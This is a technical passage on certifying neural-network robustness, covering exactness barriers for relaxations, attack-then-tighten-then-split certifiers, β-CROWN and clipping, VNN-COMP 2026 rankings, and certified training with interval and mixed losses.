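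The barrier needs at least two layers of ReLUs, because something nonlinear has to act on the false points. With one hidden layer, a tight enough relaxation can be exact, and the difficulty is to compute it. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, identify a case where this is possible with polynomials of low degree. Their relaxation proves an upper bound on the output by writing the bound minus the output as a sum of squares, plus terms that the network's constraints make non-negative. No term has a degree above four. The method is exact if:

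- each unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other unstable ReLU
- the shared inputs affect both ReLUs through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor
- each of the two can still switch either way, whatever values the shared inputs take
- the output being bounded also depends on the shared inputs only through that sum.

These conditions are narrow. The layer that produces the spikes fails the second condition because its two ReLUs depend on −x₁ − 1.5x₂ and −x₁ + 1.5x₂. In an image classifier whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron, three unstable ReLUs are enough to violate the first.

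### Where an inexact bound is good enough

All these barriers concern exact bounds, but a certificate only needs a bound with the right sign. If the margin in the spike example were f + 0.1 instead of f − 0.5, the layer-by-layer bound would be 0.1, which is enough to certify the network.

The theorems also prove only that a network designed to defeat each method exists, not that training tends to produce one. Salman and colleagues' measurements show that the barrier's effect depends on how the network was trained. The barrier prevents many robust images from being certified on networks trained in the ordinary way or on attacks, but it accounts for less than three percentage points in the table above on networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

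Even intervals can, in principle, give near-exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance on every box. Some network therefore approximates max(x₁, x₂) with interval bounds that are never off by more than 0.01, although no network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds. The theorem does not show whether training would find a network with near-exact interval bounds.

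### Rewriting the network

The cap on z_B is a simple case of a general trick. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any ReLU network and any one convex set of inputs with flat faces, there is an equivalent network on which joint constraints within each layer give exact bounds. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of the output f on that set. The new network outputs

m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − M).

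On real inputs this equals f. The inputs to the two ReLUs always differ by M − m, so their outputs differ by an amount between 0 and M − m. A joint relaxation preserves this linear inequality, so the new output stays between m and M even if the relaxed f does not. In the spike example, m is 1 and M is 2, so the false value f = 0 becomes 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, the true minimum.

This is circular as a way to certify networks, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, because m is the number the certifier has to find. Guessing m does not help, because clipping the spike network's output at 0.8 leaves the function unchanged only if the true minimum is at least 0.8, and proving that is the original problem.

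They present the theorem as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot match. On one fixed set of inputs, though, even intervals can match it if the two ReLUs come one after the other:

M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m)).

The inner ReLU keeps the value from falling below m, and the outer one keeps it from rising above M. This does not contradict Baader and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which concerns a single network with exact bounds on every box. The clipping theorem does not guarantee such a network for joint constraints either. For the maximum of two inputs, however, the hull of the ReLU layer does give exact bounds on every box, because the output x₂ + h is linear in the input and the single ReLU h.

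### Splitting the inputs

Exactness also returns if the certifier cuts the input set into pieces that stay convex as they pass through the layers. In the spike example, three pieces are enough:

| Piece of the input square | First-layer outputs | Smallest value of f |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU for u₁ inactive | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 1 |
| ReLU for u₁ active, ReLU for u₂ inactive | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 1 |
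| both active | triangle without the spikes | 1 |

None of the three sets of outputs contains (1, 1). Even the triangle relaxation now gives the exact lower bound of 1 on each piece, which proves that the network is robust.

The number of pieces can grow quickly. Mao and colleagues consider a network that finds the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another. With single-neuron bounds, finding the exact range means splitting until every ReLU is stable, which takes 2^(d−1) pieces, or 512 for ten inputs. Joint constraints give the exact range without any split. Mao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case over the order of splits, joint constraints never need more pieces than single-neuron ones. These counts are for exact bounds, however. A certifier that only has to prove robustness can stop splitting a piece as soon as the lower bound on the margin there is positive,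 so it may need far fewer pieces.

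## Resolving inconclusive cases by attack, tighter constraints and splitting

An inconclusive result can mean that the network has an adversarial example in the ball, or only that the enclosure is too large. To find out which, a certifier usually searches for an adversarial example, then tightens the enclosure, and finally splits the problem into cases. Each step tends to take more time than the one before. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, follows this order. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If none violates the property, NNV computes a coarse enclosure, then a tighter one, and turns to exact analysis only if both are inconclusive.

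### Searching for a counterexample

An attack such as PGD is fast, and if it succeeds, it proves that the network is not robust. The certifier can then stop, because no amount of tightening can prove that a non-robust network is robust. In the two-input network with T = 0.9, PGD started at (0.6, 0.4) succeeds by raising x₁ to 1, where the margin is −0.1.

With T = 1.25, the same attack ends at a margin of 0.25, so the true smallest margin is at most 0.25. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.25, so the true value lies between −0.25 and 0.25. If the attack had ended at 0.001, only a nearly exact bound could prove robustness, and the certifier would probably need a long search.

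SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in VNN-COMP 2026, shows roughly how far attacks go on their own. It runs PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if their bounds are inconclusive. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples in the main part of the competition, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. But SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. It ran without a GPU and returned results on fewer benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap. The contrast was sharpest on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. There, SuperSimple found all 33 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but proved none of the 127 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. The benchmark's designers had made proofs harder by removing images that CROWN alone could verify.

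The certifier can reasonably stop attacking once new starting points keep leading to about the same positive margin. It should still run later candidates through the real network, such as the input at the worst point of a relaxed problem. The VNN-COMP benchmark SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Agate, another entry, ran its attack and its proof search in parallel, so it needed no rule for when to switch.

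### Constraints on several neurons

If the attack fails, the certifier can first optimise the slopes α. If that is not enough, it can add constraints that link several neurons. Adding them before splitting makes sense because all the later cases can use them.

The triangle relaxation of the two-input network lacks the constraint a + h ≤ 1, where a = ReLU(x₂) and h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A certifier can find this constraint by checking both states of the unstable ReLU, since a + h equals x₁ when that ReLU is active and x₂ when it is inactive, and neither input exceeds 1. Adding the constraint lowers the upper limit on z_B from 1.5 to 1, which proves robustness for T = 1.25.

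PRIMA, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies this idea to small, overlapping groups of neurons. It computes constraints for the separate cases, combines them into an approximate hull for each group, and uses the constraints from all the groups together. The groups must be small because k unstable ReLUs can have 2ᵏ combinations of states, which means eight cases for three neurons and 1,024 for ten.

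*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* adds joint constraints for only a few neurons. It starts with ordinary single-neuron bounds and, if these are inconclusive, selects neurons with rules that other verifiers use to decide where to split. These rules are meant to identify the neurons whose relaxation loses the most precision, and a joint constraint may recover some of that precision without a split. The method then recomputes the bounds and can repeat the process.

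With this change, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries than its basic version in tests on fully connected MNIST networks, with 17% less running time. The tests compared the method with other bounding methods in Marabou, so they do not show how it would perform against the leading GPU tools.

A cutting plane is an inequality that removes the relaxation's current worst point without removing any real solution. For example, a + h ≤ 1 is a cutting plane because a + h is 1.5 at the triangle relaxation's worst point. Adding only the constraints that the current worst point violates can keep the problem much smaller than adding every constraint the certifier can derive.

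α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. The second learns from cases that the verifier has already settled. Let s₁ be 1 if the first ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and define s₂ in the same way. Suppose the verifier has proved that there is no counterexample with the first ReLU active and the second inactive. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy s₁ ≤ s₂. The verifier can add this inequality to all the other cases, which saves it from examining the same combination again. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in 2026, uses a related technique from logic solvers called conflict-driven clause learning.

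### Semidefinite and doubly non-negative relaxations

A different way past the single-neuron barrier is to keep track of products of neuron values. Write p = ReLU(v) for the positive part of a ReLU's input and n = ReLU(−v) for the size of its negative part. The following conditions describe the ReLU exactly:

p ≥ 0,  n ≥ 0,  p − n = v,  pn = 0.

Only the last one is nonlinear. At the triangle's worst point in the two-input network, p and n are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25 instead of 0. The triangle allows this because it has no constraint on the product.

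A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for every product and arranges these variables in a matrix Z. The condition pn = 0 then becomes linear, since it only sets one entry of Z to 0. Requiring the entries of Z to be products of the same underlying numbers is hard, so the relaxation imposes a weaker requirement, that Z be positive semidefinite. This means that wᵀZw is at least 0 for every vector w, which holds for true products because wᵀZw is then the square of a real number.

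Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, also require every entry of Z to be at least 0. Actual solutions meet this condition because p and n, and therefore their products, are never negative. The result is the doubly non-negative relaxation, which is at least as tight as the standard semidefinite one. They cite earlier experiments in which leaving out the non-negativity condition produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴. An exact version requires Z = BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries, but even checking whether a given matrix has this form is NP-hard.

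Zhang, Papalia and colleagues compared the bounds with exact answers on 100 ReLU networks. The doubly non-negative bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the standard semidefinite relaxation left significant gaps.

The difficulty is running time, because Z has n² entries for n variables and each step of a standard interior-point solver takes time proportional to n³. *(DNN)²* writes Z as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so n = 1,000 requires 2,000 entries instead of a million. In the tests, the running time of this method grew roughly in proportion to network size, while the interior-point solver's grew cubically.

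The smaller problem is not convex, so its solver can stop at a local minimum. The value there may be higher than the relaxation's true minimum, in which case it is not a sound lower bound on the margin. The method therefore needs a certificate that the solution is globally optimal. It builds a second matrix from the solution and a set of multipliers, and the solution is optimal if this matrix is positive semidefinite. A solution can have many sets of multipliers, and the set the solver returns may fail this check even when another would pass, so the method searches for one that passes. Without a certificate, the value cannot be used in a proof, whereas the dual bounds in α-CROWN are sound wherever the optimiser stops. None of the tool descriptions in VNN-COMP 2026 mentions semidefinite relaxations.

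### Branch and bound

If tightening is not enough, the certifier can split the problem. In the two-input network, it splits at x₁ = x₂, where the unstable ReLU switches. The network is linear in each half, so the bounds there are exact. With T = 1.25, the smallest margin is 0.25 in both halves, which proves robustness on the whole square.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases. It takes one, chooses an unstable ReLU, and splits the case into one where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It then computes a lower bound on the margin for each new case. If the bound is positive, the verifier discards the case as proved, and otherwise it adds it to the list. The network is robust if the list becomes empty, and not robust if the verifier finds a real counterexample.

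The process must end, because each split fixes one ReLU and a linear program can settle any case with no unstable ReLUs left. But 20 levels of splits can produce about a million cases, so in practice the verifier stops at a time limit and reports any unresolved input as undecided. Before then, it can compare the lowest bound on its list with the smallest margin found by any attack. If the gap has barely narrowed after many splits, more time may not help much.

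### How a split enters the bound

A split makes the chosen ReLU linear, which is easy to include in the calculation. It also limits the inputs to those that put the ReLU in the chosen state. This restriction is harder to include because the remaining inputs no longer form a box, and bound propagation is fast largely because the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find.

β-CROWN, the method behind the β in α,β-CROWN, keeps the box and adds a multiplier for the split. Suppose the verifier is working on the half with x₁ ≤ x₂ and has to bound a margin of

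0.2 + x₂ − 0.5x₁.

Over the whole square, the smallest value is −0.3, at (1, 0), but that point is in the other half. In the half with x₁ ≤ x₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ is never positive. Adding β(x₁ − x₂), for any β ≥ 0, can therefore only lower the expression, which becomes

0.2 + (β − 0.5)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂.

The minimum of this new expression over the whole square is a lower bound for the half. The bound is still −0.3 with β = 0, but with β = 0.5 it is 0.2, the exact minimum for the half.

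In Wong and Kolter's backward recursion, this changes only the value at the input of the split ReLU, which becomes q̂ + β if the ReLU is active and −β if it is inactive. The verifier can optimise the β values together with the α values by gradient steps. As with α, every allowed choice of β gives a sound bound.

### Choosing where to split

A good choice of ReLU can save many later splits. One simple rule splits the unstable ReLU that most reduces Wong and Kolter's bound J. In the last term of J, each unstable ReLU lowers the bound by −l · max(q, 0). In the two-input network, this loss is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the gap between the bound T − 1.5 and the true smallest margin T − 1. The rule takes almost no extra time because the backward pass has already computed l and q, but it doesn't account for how a split would tighten the ranges in later layers. A slower rule computes bounds for both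 halves of several candidate splits and keeps the split that works best.

The verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. PyRAT, which finished third in 2026, splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones. In the two-input network, halving the range of one input at a time takes four pieces to prove robustness for T = 1.25:

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Triangle's limit on z_B | Lower bound on the margin |
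|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.167 | 0.083 |

Splitting the ReLU needed only two pieces because the cut followed the line where the network's slope changes. Input splitting works best when there are few inputs, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

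### Shrinking the problem between splits

After a split, the ranges l and u of the other hidden neurons often become narrower. Most verifiers keep the original ranges anyway and update only the final bound, because recomputing every hidden neuron's range for every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the hidden ranges with two faster methods.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs. For T = 1.25, the triangle relaxation gave the margin in the two-input network a lower bound of 0.75 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This bound is positive wherever x₁ + x₂ < 1.5, so any counterexample must have x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard three quarters of the square and keep only the part where both inputs are between 0.5 and 1.

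On this smaller square, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the triangle gives 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ as a new lower bound on the margin. The bound is positive everywhere except at (1, 1), where it is 0. A second round of clipping leaves only that point. Running the network there gives a margin of 0.25, which completes the proof of robustness without any split.

On larger networks, the method stores the linear bounds on each hidden neuron from an earlier pass and re-evaluates them on the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with about 10 seconds to recompute all the bounds.

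Complete clipping keeps the exact constraint instead of enclosing the remaining inputs in a box. It finds the best multiplier β for each hidden neuron's bound. The bound is piecewise linear in β, with a breakpoint wherever an input's coefficient becomes zero. In the β-CROWN example above, the breakpoints are β = 0.5 and β = 1. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints and finds the best one without gradient steps. When there are several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

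Zhou and colleagues compared this method with Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, limited to ten iterations. Their method took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 for their method and 0.0007 for Gurobi.

Across their benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96%. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists figures for two of these benchmarks in *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* and *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*. LSNC concerns the stability of a drone controller, and NN4Sys contains networks for databases and video streaming.

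| Method | LSNC cases | LSNC time | NN4Sys cases | NN4Sys time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

All three versions verified the same number of properties on each benchmark. On LSNC, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%. On NN4Sys, it roughly halved the number of cases but took 80% longer, because the extra work on each case outweighed the savings. Relaxed clipping saved less on LSNC but reduced the running time on both benchmarks.

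### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP compares complete verification tools that combine many of these methods. In 2026, its main track, called the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that teams could choose between cloud machines of equal cost, with or without GPUs. The organisers ran all the tools, using settings the teams provided. Tools earned no bonus for finishing before the time limit.

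The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportionate share, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The leading tools, with SuperSimple for comparison, were:

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
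| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had the best or joint-best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. The first five tools were much closer in the number of counterexamples they found than in the number of properties they proved. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

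The ranking depends partly on who designs the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the regular track's benchmarks, and Stanley Bak, who co-developed Vibecheck and helped organise the competition, proposed or co-proposed three. The two tools also came first and second in the smaller extended track, with 600 and 574 points.

Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI system writes from people's descriptions of what they want. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, α-CROWN-style slope optimisation and an exact solver for problems with yes-or-no variables. It also has a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect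 results in the regular track.

An older tool from the same group, nnenum, finished eleventh with 489.3 points, although it ran without a GPU and entered fewer benchmarks. Most of Vibecheck's methods were already public, as was α,β-CROWN's code, so Vibecheck's score is good evidence that AI coding tools can help a small team build a competitive verifier quickly, but weaker evidence that they can invent better verification methods.

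### Which networks the tools can handle

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. The results of α,β-CROWN on eight benchmarks, with average time limits worked out from each benchmark's total, were:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
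| VGGNet16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 100% |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 209 s | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 61.5% |

The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves few neurons unstable. The vision transformers contain several kinds of nonlinear operation that are harder to enclose than a ReLU. The designers of the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer benchmarks removed images that were easy to verify, so the share solved would be higher on an ordinary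 sample of images.

The ReluSplitter benchmark tests the effect of unstable neurons more directly. It includes both original networks and versions rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The rewritten networks had longer time limits. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, PyRAT solved 78%, and SuperSimple, which does not split, solved 43%.

Longer time limits do not always help either. One benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to certify, but its designer deliberately included instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of that benchmark.

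On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, so it would rarely expose a false proof.

No tool proved any of the properties for the traffic-sign networks. These networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1, so a tiny change in the input can switch a value from one to the other. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool settled the other nine.

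## Training a network to pass the test, and how that moves its boundary

Certified training changes the network's weights so that the enclosing set does not cross the decision boundary, whereas attacks, tighter constraints and splitting leave the weights unchanged.

Networks trained in the ordinary way mostly fail the test, partly because they really are fragile. PGD with ε = 0.1 fooled Wong and Kolter's ordinarily trained MNIST network on most test images. But the test also failed on every remaining image, so the guaranteed upper bound on the error was 100%. If the network was in fact robust on any of those remaining images, the enclosing set was too large for the test to certify it.

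Training on attacks makes a network more robust without making it easy to certify, because passing the test also requires a tight enclosure. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with ε = 2/255. The network classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, but branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500.

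### Minimising a bound on the worst-case loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If y is the correct label and m_j is the margin against rival class j, the loss is

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)),

where the sum runs over the rivals. It is close to 0 when every margin is large, and it rises when any margin falls. For robustness, training should minimise the largest loss in the ball around each example, but finding that loss is as hard as exact verification.

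Wong and Kolter's Theorem 2 puts a computable bound in its place. Replacing each margin with the lower bound b_j from their backward pass can only raise the loss, so for every input in the ball,

L ≤ ln(1 + Σ e^(−b_j)).

The theorem holds for any loss that depends only on differences between logits and never falls when an incorrect class's logit rises. Wong and Kolter call the right-hand side the robust loss. Standard software can compute how this loss changes with each weight, including through the weight's effect on the hidden neurons' ranges l and u, so gradient descent can reduce it.

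In the two-input network with T = 1.25, the losses for the example at (0.5, 0.5) are:

| Margin used | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the original input | 0.75 | 0.387 |
| True smallest margin in the square | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| Triangle bound | −0.25 | 0.826 |
| Interval bound | −0.75 | 1.137 |

With three or more classes, the robust loss can exceed the true worst loss even if every b_j is exact, because the margins over different rival classes may reach their minimums at different inputs. Suppose two margins are 1 + t and 1 − t, with t between −1 and 1. Each can fall to 0, but not at the same input. The true worst loss is 0.759, while the robust loss uses 0 for both margins and is ln 3, or 1.099.

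### Moving the boundary

Suppose training can change only T in the two-input network. Raising T raises every bound on the margin of class A, so gradient descent on the robust loss increases T. The triangle test passes once T exceeds 1.5, and the interval test once T exceeds 2. The corner of the decision boundary therefore moves from (1.25, 1.25) to beyond (1.5, 1.5) with the triangle test, or beyond (2, 2) with the interval test, although the network was already robust at T = 1.25.

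That extra distance can make the network less robust on other examples. Suppose we add a training example of class B at (1.8, 0.5), also with ε = 0.5. The smallest logit of B in its square is 1.3, so both examples are robust when T is between 1 and 1.3. The triangle test certifies the A example only when T is above 1.5, and by then the boundary cuts through the square around the B example. With intervals, T has to exceed 2, and the network then misclassifies the B example itself. Real training can change all the weights, so it can also tighten the enclosure instead of pushing the boundary outwards.

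Wong and Kolter illustrate this with 12 randomly placed and randomly labeled points in a unit square. Any two points were at least 0.16 apart in one coordinate or the other, so squares extending 0.08 to each side of them did not overlap, and some boundary could separate them all. When a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons each was trained in the ordinary way, its boundary ran through some of the squares. Training on the robust loss instead produced a boundary that avoided every square, and the test certified all 12 points. There were no held-out points, so the example shows only that the method can fit such a boundary.

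### The results of 2018

On real data, Wong and Kolter's training lowered the guaranteed limits on test error sharply, but it also raised the error on unaltered inputs:

| Data | ε | Training | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under PGD | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
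| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | Robust loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and the activity data come from smartphone sensors. On all three datasets, the robustly trained network's true worst-case error lies between the error found by PGD and the guaranteed limit, which are less than three percentage points apart. Robust training raised the error on unaltered pictures slightly for MNIST but more than doubled it for Fashion-MNIST.

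Training on the robust loss left few unstable neurons in the MNIST network, which made the enclosure tighter and faster to compute. In the third layer, about 90% of the neurons were always inactive. Many of the weights shrank to zero, including every weight in some convolutional filters. Wong and Kolter attribute this sparsity to the term ε‖q̂₁‖₁ in their bound, which penalises sensitivity to each input coordinate.

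Even so, 100 passes through the MNIST training set took about five hours on one GPU, between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. Some runs failed to converge when they started at ε = 0.1. Starting at 0.05 and raising ε gradually over the first 50 passes fixed this.

### Training on intervals

Wong and Kolter called interval-style bounds "essentially vacuous", which was true of the random networks they tested. Gowal and colleagues put the interval bound into the training loss anyway. Training adapts the network to the bound because gradient descent shrinks weights that widen the intervals without improving the margin enough to compensate.

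Early in training the intervals are so wide that the robust loss gives little useful direction. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased ε slowly over hundreds of passes and minimised a mixture,

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × robust loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Later work found better starting weights and a regularisation term that keep the intervals under control, which shortened this phase. Many researchers also dropped the gradual change in κ. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, that was a mistake. When it tuned κ along with the other settings, interval training gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the final margin, gained almost six percentage points in accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images over its best earlier results.

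### Why looser bounds can train better

Networks trained on interval bounds often end up with higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter bounds, even though a tighter bound on the worst-case loss should be better to minimise. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that attributed this to the shape of the loss. With tighter bounds, the loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, and it has more local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

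The paper's smallest example is a single neuron, 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. CROWN gives the ReLU's lower line a slope of 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise, so its lower bound on the output is w if w is positive and 1 otherwise. Suppose gradient descent minimises this bound, starting from w = 0.5. It lowers w, and the bound falls towards 0. Once a step takes w to 0 or below, the bound jumps to 1. The bound is flat there, so descent stops at a worse value than the 0.5 it started from. The interval bound is 1 up to w = 1 and equals w after that, so it never jumps.

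As a remedy, Balauca and colleagues propose adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training and minimising the average loss over the noise. They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable, under mild conditions on how fast the loss grows. On a small convolutional network, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost completely.

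They estimated the smoothed loss in two ways. PGPE needs only the value of the loss at many randomly shifted sets of weights, while RGS also uses gradients and is up to 40 times as fast. In one comparison, the certified accuracies were:

| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.55 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.68 | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
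| DeepPoly | 2.93 | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tighter the bounds, the better the results, which supports the explanation. Without smoothing, intervals do best, but DeepPoly still beats the looser CROWN-IBP, so looseness alone is not an advantage. The best smoothed result beats ordinary interval training by only 0.65 points.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites another reason interval training succeeds. Training on intervals tightens the resulting network's interval bounds, while training on other bounds does not have this effect.

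### Mixing attacks with bounds

The loss at an input found by an attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the robust loss is an upper bound. Most recent methods train on something in between. The simplest, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

α × interval loss + (1 − α) × attack loss.

In the two-input example with T = 1.25, PGD finds the true smallest margin, so the attack loss is 0.576. The interval loss is 1.137, and giving it a weight of α = 0.1 makes the average loss 0.632. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, which gives a margin of 0.15 and a loss of 0.621.

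SABR instead computes intervals over a smaller box around an input found by an attack. If the box in the example covers only inputs between 0.8 and 1, the interval bound on z_B falls from 2 to 1.2, and the bound on the margin rises from −0.75 to 0.05. The new bounds hold only inside the smaller box, not over the rest of the square. None of these mixed losses is guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The final certificates are still valid because a sound verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the trained network over the whole ball.

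At α = 0, no bound remains in the loss. Hamidi and Ye (2024) train this way in *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks via Learning Confined Adversarial Polytopes*, although they aim to shrink the reachable set. For each training image, they draw ten random perturbations and use 40 gradient steps to push the resulting outputs away from their average, towards the corners of the set. They then add the squared distances between these outputs and the average to the ordinary loss, so that training pulls the corners inwards.

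On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the network classified 83.04% of unaltered images correctly and 50.24% under AutoAttack. TRADES, an established attack-based method, reached 82.41% and 49.37%. But the sampled outputs all lie inside the reachable set, so moving them away from the boundary gives no certificate.

### Results in 2026

Two recent methods add a teacher, a network trained on attacks alone. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certified network to match the values that enter the teacher's last layer. AD-CERT, the method of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the certified network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. Matching probabilities also sets a finite target for the margins. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the target margin between them is ln 8, about 2.1, whereas ordinary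 cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows. Both methods keep intervals in the loss because the teachers are almost impossible to certify.

The current benchmark in VNN-COMP for networks of this kind uses MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report accuracies for its six networks, three of them with the usual seven-layer convolutional design, CNN-7, and three with wider layers. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images followed by certified accuracy:

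| Network or method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| VNN-COMP 2026, CNN-7 | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.21% / 27.81% |
| VNN-COMP 2026, wide CNN-7 | 85.37% / 60.28% | 57.74% / 34.60% | 41.89% / 28.35% |
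| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

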